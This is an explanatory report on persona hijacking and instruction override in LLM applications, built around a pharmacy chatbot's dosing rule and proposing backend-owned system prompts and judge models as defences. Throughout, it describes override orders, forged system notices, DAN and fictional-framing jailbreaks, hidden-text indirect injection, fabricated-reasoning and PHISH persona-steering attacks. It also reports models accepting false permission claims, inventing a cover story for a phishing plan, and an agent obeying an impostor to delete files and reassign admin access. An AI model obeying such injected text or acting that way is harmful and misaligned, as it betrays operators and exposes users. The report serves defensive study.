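# Persona hijacking and instruction override in LLM applications: backend-owned system prompts and independent judge models as defences

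## How an LLM application is instructed, and who can write the instructions

An LLM application is software that passes its users' messages to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives, and shows them its replies. The company behind the application usually pays a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model, and gives it written instructions in ordinary language about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. Users also write to the model in ordinary language, and some try to replace the company's instructions with their own. *Instruction override* means getting the model to follow a user's or a third party's text instead of the governing instructions. *Persona hijacking* means getting it to take on a character whose behaviour departs from the persona or policy the company set, often as a way to override the instructions.

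An online pharmacy might put a customer-service assistant on its website to track parcels, explain the returns policy and answer general questions about products. Its most important rule is that it must not give doses for individual patients. It may mention that the leaflet has a dosing table, but if a parent asks how many millilitres to give their child, it must refer them to a pharmacist. The pharmacy set this rule itself, and the model's general training is unlikely to enforce it, since a general-purpose chatbot will often work out the same dose for anyone who asks.

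### One request, from the browser to the model and back

A parent opens a pharmacy's chat window and asks how much of the paracetamol syrup in her basket to give a four-year-old who weighs 16 kilos. The chat window is part of the *client*, the web page or app running on her device. She controls that device, and she can use the tools built into any browser to read and change whatever the page sends. The client sends her question over the internet to the *backend*, the server that the pharmacy controls.

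The backend fetches the *system prompt*, which contains the pharmacy's governing instructions and goes to the model ahead of the conversation. It then adds the earlier turns of the chat, any material it has looked up, such as the syrup's leaflet, and the new question, and sends everything to the provider. The model that writes the reply the customer sees is called the *responder*. The backend stores this reply and returns it to the client for display. Some designs add a *judge*, a separate model that decides whether a message or a reply breaks the policy.

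The backend sends a list of messages, each with a *role*, a label that identifies the source of the text to the model. The system and developer roles are for those who run the service, user is for the customer, assistant is for the model's earlier replies, and tool is for material that software has fetched. Pozo Ramos's glossary entry *system prompt* (October 2026) lists the different places where providers put the governing instructions. OpenAI's chat interface takes them as a first message with the role developer, while Anthropic's and Google's take them in a separate field of the request. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, "system message" refers only to OpenAI's own rules, which outrank the developer's. The pharmacy's text is its system prompt under any of these arrangements.

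*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what each label means. A user label marks text as external, possibly hostile, and in need of an answer. An assistant label marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. A tool label marks external material that the model may use but should never obey. The labels are therefore also ranked, and providers train their models to respect this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, tool.

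Before the model processes the list of messages, software joins them into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number. Special tokens mark where one role's message ends and the next begins. OpenAI publishes a Python package that does this for its gpt-oss models. The developer passes in a conversation of system, developer and user messages, names the assistant as the next speaker, and gets back a single sequence for the model to continue. In *Prompt injection*, a running collection of his posts on the subject, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that any difference between instructions and user input is flattened into a list of integers.

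Databases have a similar weakness to SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste a user's text straight into a database command, so that a crafted "username" becomes part of the command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same separation for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture. Role tokens do mark which text in the stream may give orders, so HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, overstates the problem when it describes the stream as having no such marks. But role tokens work only as far as the model has learned to follow them, whereas the database's separation holds whatever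 the user types.

Many chat interfaces also keep no memory between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless, so every request must carry the whole conversation so far. Anthropic tells developers to append each reply to the list as an assistant message and send the longer list next time. When the parent asks her fifth question, the model reads the system prompt and the four earlier questions and replies again, because it has no other record of what it told her.

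The interface also does not require earlier assistant turns to have come from Claude, and Anthropic presents inventing them as a normal technique. A developer might write one to show the model the tone he wants. Applications normally resend the conversation with each request, but message threads, a beta feature, keep it on Anthropic's side so that each request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

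### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Following Ye and colleagues, this report defines *prompt injection* as text that takes on the authority of a more trusted source. A *jailbreak* gets a model to break its safety rules. Either can happen to the pharmacy without the other.

Suppose a customer's message includes a paragraph formatted like an internal notice from the pharmacy, saying that the dosing rule no longer applies. This is prompt injection, because the user's text is presented as the developer's. It is hardly a jailbreak, since reading a dose off a leaflet breaks none of the model maker's safety rules. If another customer asks for a bedtime story that explains how to synthesise an illegal drug, that is a jailbreak, because it targets the refusals that the maker trained into the model. This customer doesn't claim anyone else's authority, and the request could work just as well without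 a system prompt. The two attacks overlap when a customer forges the pharmacy notice to get the synthesis instructions.

Security writers disagree about how to separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and uses jailbreaking for attacks on the model's own safety filters. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as injection only when it impersonates a role with more privilege. A customer who simply insists that she is a nurse would probably be injecting a prompt by Willison's definition, because the backend joins her text to the pharmacy's prompt, but not by Ye and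 colleagues', because a nurse is still a user. If she gets her dose, it is an instruction override under either definition.

The distinction matters in practice because, as Willison warns, a detection product trained on known jailbreaks may catch a famous trick but miss a request that is harmful only in one particular application. In the pharmacy example, a general safety filter would probably not flag a polite question about millilitres of syrup, and only someone who knows the pharmacy's policy can tell that the answer breaks it. Injection and jailbreaking also overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can reach them, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences that rely on a model to spot injections.

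The problem came to public notice in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandoning a translation task because the text it was meant to translate contained an instruction to do something else. Adding a warning about such tricks to the prompt did not help. The next day Willison proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often simple handwritten attacks succeeded against 35 application prompts. It reported success rates of up to 58.6% for *goal hijacking*, which makes the model print text of the attacker's choosing, and up to 23.6% for *prompt leaking*, which makes it reveal its system prompt. The most capable of the five GPT-3 models compared was also the easiest to hijack.

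Those models are long out of date, but prompt injection still tops OWASP's list, whose third edition came out in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few cases of actual harm are on record. According to HackerDNA, a vote among practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%, so first place mostly reflects expert judgement. OWASP explains the shortage of incidents by pointing out that an organisation that blocks an attack has no incident to report. That may be true, but there would also be few incidents if few people had attempted attacks.

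### Where an attacker can write

HackerDNA's rule of thumb for testers is to list everything that enters the model's context and treat any part an outsider can write to as a way in. The pharmacy has five places to check.

Anyone can write the user message, because the assistant is built to accept text from strangers. The backend correctly labels this text as the user's, so an attacker who can't write anywhere else can influence the model only through the wording of the message.

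The risk is greater if outsiders can write the message list itself. The model's interface requires the whole conversation with each request, so some developers let the browser keep the list and send it with every new question. A customer can then edit the list before it leaves her device. She can insert an assistant turn in which the assistant appears to have already given a dose, and the model will receive it labelled as its own words. Ye and colleagues cite faked records of earlier compliance among the known forms of attack. If the backend also accepts whatever roles the client supplies, she can add a system message, and on recent Claude models a system message partway through a conversation has the same authority as the system prompt at the top.

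Keeping the history on the pharmacy's server prevents that kind of editing. But the stored turns still contain what the customer typed and what the responder wrote under her influence. A sentence she plants in her second message is included in every later request in the conversation. If the assistant keeps longer-term notes about its customers, the sentence may remain after the conversation ends. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists memory persistence among OWASP's additions this year to its entry on prompt injection.

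People who never open the chat window can instruct the model through the documents it retrieves. If the assistant looks up product pages to answer questions, a supplier can put instructions in a description and a shopper can put them in a review. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection. Willison describes a demonstration from May 2023 that was also a persona hijack. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could read the web page open beside it, and someone built a page that brought back "Sydney", a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress. The page contained text in one-pixel type, disguised as a system error report, that gave the assistant its old name and declared its output unrestricted. Readers may be unable to notice such text. HackerDNA points to Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model as tokens.

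The last place where someone can write instructions is the store that holds the system prompt, which may be a file in the code repository, a row in a database, or a form in an admin tool where staff adjust the wording. Anyone who can edit the prompt there doesn't need to trick the model, because the backend will send the altered text labelled as the pharmacy's and the model will be right to treat it that way. An attacker could do this with a stolen staff password. Pozo Ramos says companies usually protect production prompts from editing by users, keep versions of them and audit them. If the application has a judge, the judge's instructions are kept in a similar store.

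### The defended design in outline

The defended design divides the work between the backend and two models. For the parent's question about the syrup, the path looks like this:

1. Client to backend: her new message, with no roles and no history attached.
2. Backend to responder: the system prompt from the pharmacy's own store, the conversation from its own records, and the new message under the label user.
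3. Responder to backend: a draft reply, which she does not yet see.
4. Backend to judge, as a separate request: the dosing policy, her message and the draft.
5. Judge to backend: a *verdict*, a machine-readable decision such as allow or block.
6. Backend to client: the draft if the verdict is allow, and otherwise a fixed message that sends her to a pharmacist. If no valid verdict arrives, the backend blocks the draft, which engineers call failing secure.

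## How user text takes on the authority of the system prompt

A customer cannot change the user label on her message by typing a different one. Ye and colleagues explain that chat services clean the input, so a role marker she types may reach the model as ordinary characters instead of the special token. Her text can still override the pharmacy's rules, because the label is only one factor in whose instructions the responder follows.

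### Orders, imitations and claims

The most direct method is an order to disregard everything before it, as in the examples Riley Goodside posted in 2022. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), a classification of jailbreaking techniques, calls this context ignoring. Users can also imitate the system prompt by formatting a message as a configuration notice, stating that the assistant is now running in an administrator mode, or just writing their demands in capital letters, since even typography can suggest authority. A customer can also send an ordinary-looking message that makes a claim about herself, for instance that she is a ward nurse or that head office has cleared her to receive doses.

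Giarrusso and colleagues counted how often such methods worked for 48 master's students in Rome, who each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations. The success rate was 14.4% for persuasion, which includes appeals to authority, 11.9% for the family of techniques that includes context ignoring, and 11.0% for pretended privileges (11 of 100 conversations). Plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time (7 of 110). These figures are rough, because most conversations combined several techniques and the tasks varied in difficulty. The difference between pretended privileges and plain requests could easily be due to chance.

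### Claims of permission in attackers' own logs

Evidence also comes from real attackers. *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, analyses the prompt logs of criminals, bug hunters and some people who could have been either. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep these logs on the user's machine, and according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

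Talos found that most of the time the attacker wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many attackers claimed to own the equipment they were targeting. Others described the job as a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking exercise) or a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws). One attacker wrote the claimed authorisation into the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session.

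In another log, the model objected that a plan to email millions of people about their "accounts" was close to phishing, since many of them had never signed up. The operator replied that the recipients were his former users. Because of that one sentence, the model withdrew its objection and made up a harmless reason why the data files had other companies' names on them.

Some models asked for a written scope of work or a link to the bounty programme before testing a company's systems, although repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to make them continue. Talos doesn't count the successes and refusals, and its logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so "most of the time" is the analysts' impression rather than a measured rate. These attackers were also using general-purpose assistants, for which a claim of permission is often relevant and often true, because security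 testers do attack their clients' servers. The pharmacy's rule against individual doses has no exception for nurses, so its responder has no reason to consider a user's claim to be one.

Claims of authority were less effective in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), which tested five models. The user claimed to have helped build the model. In the version given to the four hosted models, the user also asked whether the conversation alone could confirm this. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama all rejected the bare claim. The user then asked for a test that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused to set one. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would only show knowledge. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote the test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on published information about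 the models.

The accepted identity doesn't seem to have given the user any extra access. Qwen and Mistral replied that it gave none, which is weak evidence because it is only their own account. Llama kept refusing requests for passwords and internal addresses. Opening with a direct question about whether the claim could be verified may also have made refusal more likely. Talos's attackers tended to mention their permission while requesting a task, which may be why it worked so often.

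Software around a model can also rely too much on what people call themselves. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an impostor on the chat platform Discord used the display name of an AI agent's owner. The agent detected the impostor by checking the account's fixed ID. When the impostor tried again in a different channel, the agent accepted the name and complied with orders to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity must come from a component outside the model. The pharmacy's backend, for example, can identify which account is logged in.

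### Measuring whose text the model takes it to be

A forged notice should have no effect if the responder uses the label to identify whose text it is reading. Ye and colleagues attribute the notice's effect to *role confusion*, in which the model infers the text's role largely from how it sounds and gives it that role's authority, even if the label indicates a different role.

Their evidence comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at every layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for the effect of the role label alone. Ordinary chats were unsuitable training data because user messages are also full of questions and requests, which the probe might learn to detect instead.

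They therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning, meaning the working that many models write before they reply. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the label does to the hidden states. It gives each token a probability for each role. The probability of the reasoning role is called *CoTness*, after "chain of thought":

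CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state of token t. *Userness*, *Toolness* and *Systemness* are the same measure for other roles.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every label, and 85%, with only 2% Userness, when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The probe had learned nothing about style, so these results suggest that the model represents "written like reasoning" and "labelled as reasoning" similarly, and that style outweighs the label when they conflict.

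One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. Text written like a user's but labelled as tool output still scored 76% to 88% Userness and never more than 20% Toolness. Text in the assistant's style kept an even higher score for its original role. A customer who pastes a fake transcript into her message may therefore get some of the effect of forging an entry in the message list.

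### From confusion to compliance

To test whether these scores affect behaviour, Ye and colleagues used an attack that adds fabricated reasoning to a harmful request. They chose reasoning because a model is meant to act on its own conclusions without re-examining them. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. With the fabricated reasoning, the average attack success rate was about 60%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the argument's quality can't have mattered much.

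They then had another model rewrite the fabricated reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, and attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the fabricated text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the styled imitation. Across 626 attempts with and without the style, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

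Few of the pharmacy's customers will imitate a model's private reasoning, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more common attack. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. They placed the same command in 212 different framings. Some stated in plain words that the text came from the user, and others copied the message headers of other companies' models. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each framing declared.

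The agent result is a correlation, and a framing that raises Userness could also help the attack in other ways. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence that style causes the failure, because both CoTness and attack success fell when the researchers changed the style but kept the argument.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) used an adapted role probe to measure the Systemness of text inserted into documents that two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, had to process. They measured how well Systemness separated attacks from harmless text using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Systemness scored 0.82 and 0.80 for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed, as role confusion would predict. But another measure, which tracks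 how far the model's attention moves away from the original task, did better on the successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Gupta and Tembey also warn that differences in wording, length or attack type may account for some of the pattern. Role confusion is probably part of how these attacks work, but it may not fully explain them.

### Why the system prompt's own hold can be weak

Whether a model treats text as the system's seems to depend more on the text's position than on its style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. Unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. Even when they put the system prompt at the start, its Systemness fell quickly with each token.

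They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b. If other models behave the same way, they may recognise a dosing rule far down a long system prompt less strongly as the pharmacy's instruction than the greeting at the top. This could partly explain why a plain order to disregard the rules sometimes works without imitating anyone. In 160 cases where a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which one the model would follow. That is well above chance but leaves many cases unexplained.

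### Perceiving the source and recognising the attack

If the pharmacy's assistant ignores a forged notice, it may have identified the notice as the customer's text, which has no power to change the rules. Ye and colleagues call this role perception. The assistant may instead have recognised the attack because its training included many similar notices, which they call attack memorisation.

The two explanations predict different results for a new attack. If the model identifies the source of the text, it should resist a new forgery however it is worded. If it only recognises attacks, it should do well on published benchmarks but fail on phrasing unlike that in its training data.

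The evidence better fits the idea that models recognise attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work in which late-2025 models had almost perfect scores on standard benchmarks, yet human testers broke them nearly every time when they could adjust their wording after each failure. Their June 2026 write-up also cites failure rates of 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4 against a set of automated attacks. By then the leading closed models mostly resisted fabricated reasoning, apparently because they had learned to distrust reasoning that didn't sound like their own.

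Such distrust can also cause problems, because a model that can't identify the source of the reasoning it reads has to treat all of it as suspect, including its own. Similarly, if the pharmacy's assistant learned to distrust anything resembling an official notice, it might dismiss a genuine recall notice that a customer pasted in to ask whether her syrup was affected.

Misperceiving the source may not be the only problem. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probes' AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from their training. On Qwen3-8B, it was 0.999 even for attacks that the researchers had rewritten until they succeeded. Dong and colleagues call this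 a knowledge–action gap, because the model followed the injected instruction even though its hidden states contained a clear sign of the injection. When they used the probe's warning to insert short cautionary reasoning before the model acted, attack success on a difficult set of tasks fell from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

This finding is compatible with role confusion, because a model can notice something suspicious on a page and still treat the command as the user's. Gupta and Tembey's results also suggest that noticing an attack is different from resisting it. On Qwen, a detector trained to spot injections had an AUROC of 0.90 for attacks that failed but only 0.64 for attacks that succeeded. Still, Dong and colleagues' results suggest that perception probably doesn't explain every failure, as some models seem to need help acting on information they already have.

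Some of the defences Ye and colleagues describe filter out injections, and others repeat the source markings throughout the text so that the model keeps receiving the signal. Others change the model itself, either through training or by adding role information to each token's numerical representation. Ye and colleagues did not test these defences, but they propose using role probes to check whether a defence makes the model better at identifying roles or just teaches it to recognise more attack patterns. Their probe results cover only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the roles in gpt-oss-20b, their main test case, are unusually easy for a probe to separate.

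A model that correctly identified the source of every message could still give dosage information to the customer who says she is a nurse, because her message does come from the user.

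## How an adopted persona displaces the policy

The customer who says she is a nurse is lying about herself. In persona hijacking, she would instead give the assistant a new identity, such as a retired village doctor who has no patience for leaflets. This doesn't require role confusion, because the responder can recognise that the request comes from the customer and still play the part. People also want language models to be able to play parts.

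The pharmacy relies on the same ability. As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model first learns what all kinds of characters might say, and its makers then train it to play one of them, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. The pharmacy's system prompt adjusts that character in a sentence or two, for example by telling the model it is a friendly member of the customer-service team, but a customer can type a similar sentence.

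A new character can displace the policy because the pharmacy may have written its rule as part of the old character, for example with a system prompt that describes a careful assistant who never gives individual doses. Once the responder is writing as a retired doctor, the most natural next line may be a dose.

Users can declare an unrestricted character, put the request inside fiction, or gradually steer the assistant's character without naming a new one. Giarrusso and colleagues classified the Rome students' attacks on Minerva-7B and put declared characters and fiction in one family, which succeeded in 105 of 696 conversations (15.1%). They counted gradual escalation under data poisoning because it works by corrupting the conversation, and the data poisoning family succeeded in 34 of 198 (17.2%).

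### Declared characters

The best-known declared character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users told ChatGPT that it was now a different AI, with none of ChatGPT's restrictions, and had to stay in character. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts of this and other kinds that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 user accounts, and the users behind 28 of them kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of those had been online for over 240 days.

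After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But Shen and colleagues raised the most effective prompts' success rate from 48% to 86% by changing 10% of their words. OpenAI's safeguard had apparently learned to recognise particular wordings, which resembles the attack memorisation that Ye and colleagues describe.

Declared characters rarely work on the leading models today. Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, tried a DAN prompt on 12 harmful tasks. It never succeeded on GPT-4.1 or two small GPT-5 models, but it succeeded 25% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's models, each in six fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play. Only 80 of 46,956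 attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 on Claude Fable 5. Franco doesn't break the results down by disguise, but even if all 80 successes had come from the role-play, its success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been about 1%. Smaller models may still be vulnerable, since DAN prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva-7B.

### Fictional frames

A user who uses a fictional frame doesn't ask the assistant to give up its role. For example, a customer might request a short scene in which a night nurse tells a father how much paracetamol syrup to give his 16 kg daughter. Although the father is invented, the scene would state a real dose of a real medicine. A similar technique, which Giarrusso and colleagues call benign context framing, presents the request as research or an exercise, such as a quiz for new pharmacy staff.

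These framings have lost less of their effectiveness than DAN. Franco also had an uncensored model rewrite each harmful request once, using strategies such as appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Five judge models then examined the apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least four found harmful. The success rate was 3.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5, but 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1. That was close to the 8.8% for a far more laborious attack, in which the attacking model tried many versions of each request and used Fable 5.1's replies to improve them.

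Franco describes the framings that worked on Fable 5.1 as plausible professional ones, such as a researcher studying coercion or a novelist writing a violent scene. The results don't show how much of the 7.6% came from fiction rather than other kinds of persuasion. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain part of the increase.

*ADVERSA* (2026) gives similar evidence from a very small sample. An attacking model jailbroke its target in 4 of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the four jailbreaks happened in the first round, two of them when the attacker presented the request as graduate-level research.

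### Gradual steering and the PHISH study

A user can steer the assistant gradually without announcing a new persona. The user behaves as if the assistant already had a different character, and the responder comes to match it because it tends to stay consistent with the conversation so far. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, PHISH ("Persona Hijacking via Implicit Steering in History").

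The system prompt gave the model a friendly, outgoing personality and ordered it to keep that personality even if a user maliciously tried to change it. The attacker could write only user messages. These contained statements from a personality test, each with the answer that someone of the opposite character would give, but no instruction to change personality. For instance, a statement about having a soft heart came with the answer "very inaccurate".

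Sandhan and colleagues measured the result with the Big Five, a standard description of personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Before and after the attack, the model rated how well a series of statements described it, which gave a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. The *Successful Trait Influence Rate* (STIR) expresses the change as a percentage of the largest possible one:

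STIR = 100 / (4 · |T|) × Σ max(0, dᵢ · (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ))

The sum runs over T, the set of traits the attacker wants to change. For each trait i, dᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants to raise it and −1 if he wants to lower it. The 4 is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. If the attacker wants only to lower agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, STIR is 75%. A change in the wrong direction counts as zero.

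The PHISH evaluation used three sets of test questions and eight models. On the shortest set, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, PHISH scored 90% on GPT-4o and 96% on DeepSeek-V3. The lowest score was 45%, on ChatHaruhi, a model built for role-playing fixed characters. Filling the conversation with unrelated text moved no model by more than about 7%, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. A DAN-style declaration scored zero on GPT-4o, which suggests that a model can resist an announced change of character and still drift into an unannounced one.

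PHISH had the highest score in only 10 of the 24 combinations of model and test, although Sandhan and colleagues present it as the strongest attack on most models. On o3-mini, three attacks that disguised a description of the new persona, for example in a simple cipher, scored about 91% on the Big Five Inventory, against 77% for PHISH.

The main results also don't show a very gradual change, because they come from a single user message with 100 to 150 question-and-answer pairs. A separate test on GPT-4o targeted one trait at a time and spread the pairs over several turns, five per turn. The targeted trait moved further with each turn and could reach the opposite extreme. Other traits moved with it more closely than they do in people. In a test on extraversion, the correlation between extraversion and openness was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in human studies.

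These scores probably overstate how much the assistant's behaviour changes, because both the attack and the measurement consist of personality-test items. The researchers kept the attacker from seeing the measurement items, but a model could continue the pattern of answers without becoming ruder to customers.

They therefore also tried PHISH on realistic situations in tutoring, mental-health support and customer service. They wrote 30 to 45 scenarios and tested four models. People and GPT-5 rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and their ratings agreed well (a correlation of 0.87). The effect was much smaller in these situations. It reached at most about 30%, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less.

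In one customer-service scenario, a caller made sarcastic remarks about the company. DeepSeek-V3 originally planned a calm apology, but after PHISH it planned to answer with sharper remarks of its own. In a tutoring scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave almost the same reply before and after PHISH, acknowledging the student's story and steering back to the lesson.

Sandhan and colleagues tried three defences. The first put warnings before and after the user's message, telling the model to keep its original persona. This worked best until the number of hostile pairs passed a threshold, after which it failed. Giving the model five sample answers in its original persona only delayed the switch to the new one. Rewording the user's text removed the attack only some of the time. In the pharmacy's chat, a limit on message length would stop a customer from pasting in 150 personality items at once, but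 not from spreading cues over a long conversation.

None of the eight models is current, and the tests measured changes of personality, not whether the models gave forbidden answers. In studies of harmful requests, gradual attacks have had mixed results. Alobaid and colleagues' own method, which builds on fragments of the model's earlier replies, succeeded 45% of the time across seven models, compared with 9.5% for DAN. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), two older attacks almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the paper's new attack did much better.

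### Fewer refusals, but few more harmful answers

A persona can also stop a model from refusing without getting it to comply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, developed persona descriptions with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. They started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films, with names and plot details removed. In each of 40 rounds, a language model merged five pairs of descriptions and rewrote, expanded or shortened five others. The researchers then kept the 35 descriptions that produced the fewest refusals on a set of harmful requests.

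On AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the best persona reduced GPT-4o's refusals from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, while its harmful answers rose from 4.8% to 5.0%. Instead of refusing, the models mostly gave evasive answers. On a second benchmark, harmful answers increased by six to eight percentage points.

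The personas were more effective when combined with other attacks. Persuasive rewording alone got GPT-4o to give harmful answers to 54.6% of the AdvBench requests, and adding the persona raised this to 71.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the refusal mechanism and leaves the model open to a second technique. When they selected personas for harmful answers instead of for few refusals, the best persona produced more harmful answers on its own (45% against 29% on the second benchmark) but also more refusals (24% against 3%). The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a persona has made the model break its rules.

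These results also depend on where the persona is placed. Zhang and colleagues put the evolved personas in the system prompt, which a customer can do only if the application accepts a persona in the client's request. They compared positions only for the original 35 characters. On GPT-4o-mini, the most effective of these reduced AdvBench refusals to 48% when placed in the system prompt, 63% at the start of the user's message and 85% at the end. On GPT-4o, none of the original characters made much difference in any position.

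A system prompt instruction not to adopt a bad persona brought refusals on AdvBench back up to 48.5% for GPT-4o but only to 5% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Persona drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues looked for the persona in the hidden states of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as 275 characters and averaged the hidden states over each character's answers. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the trained assistant. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, near the default assistant, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average hidden state of the default assistant minus the average over the characters. A reply's position on this axis indicates how far the model has moved from its trained character.

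The researchers then gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions alone. Pushing the hidden states towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much rarer, so the axis seems to affect behaviour and not just reflect it. The models usually still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer.

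How often a model gives harmful answers depends on which character it adopts, as well as how far that character is from the assistant. In a test on Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position after adopting a role correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers in the next turn.

*Persona drift*, a gradual move away from the intended character, can also happen without an attacker. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with code or writing, and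 moved away from it when users were emotionally distressed or pressed the models about their own nature. A frightened parent writing to the pharmacy at night may resemble the distressed users more than the ones who wanted help with code.

Drift can also reverse. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in replies' positions on the axis. In one conversation, the user had made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. After some ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back towards the assistant persona and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

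To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes a hidden state only if it has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

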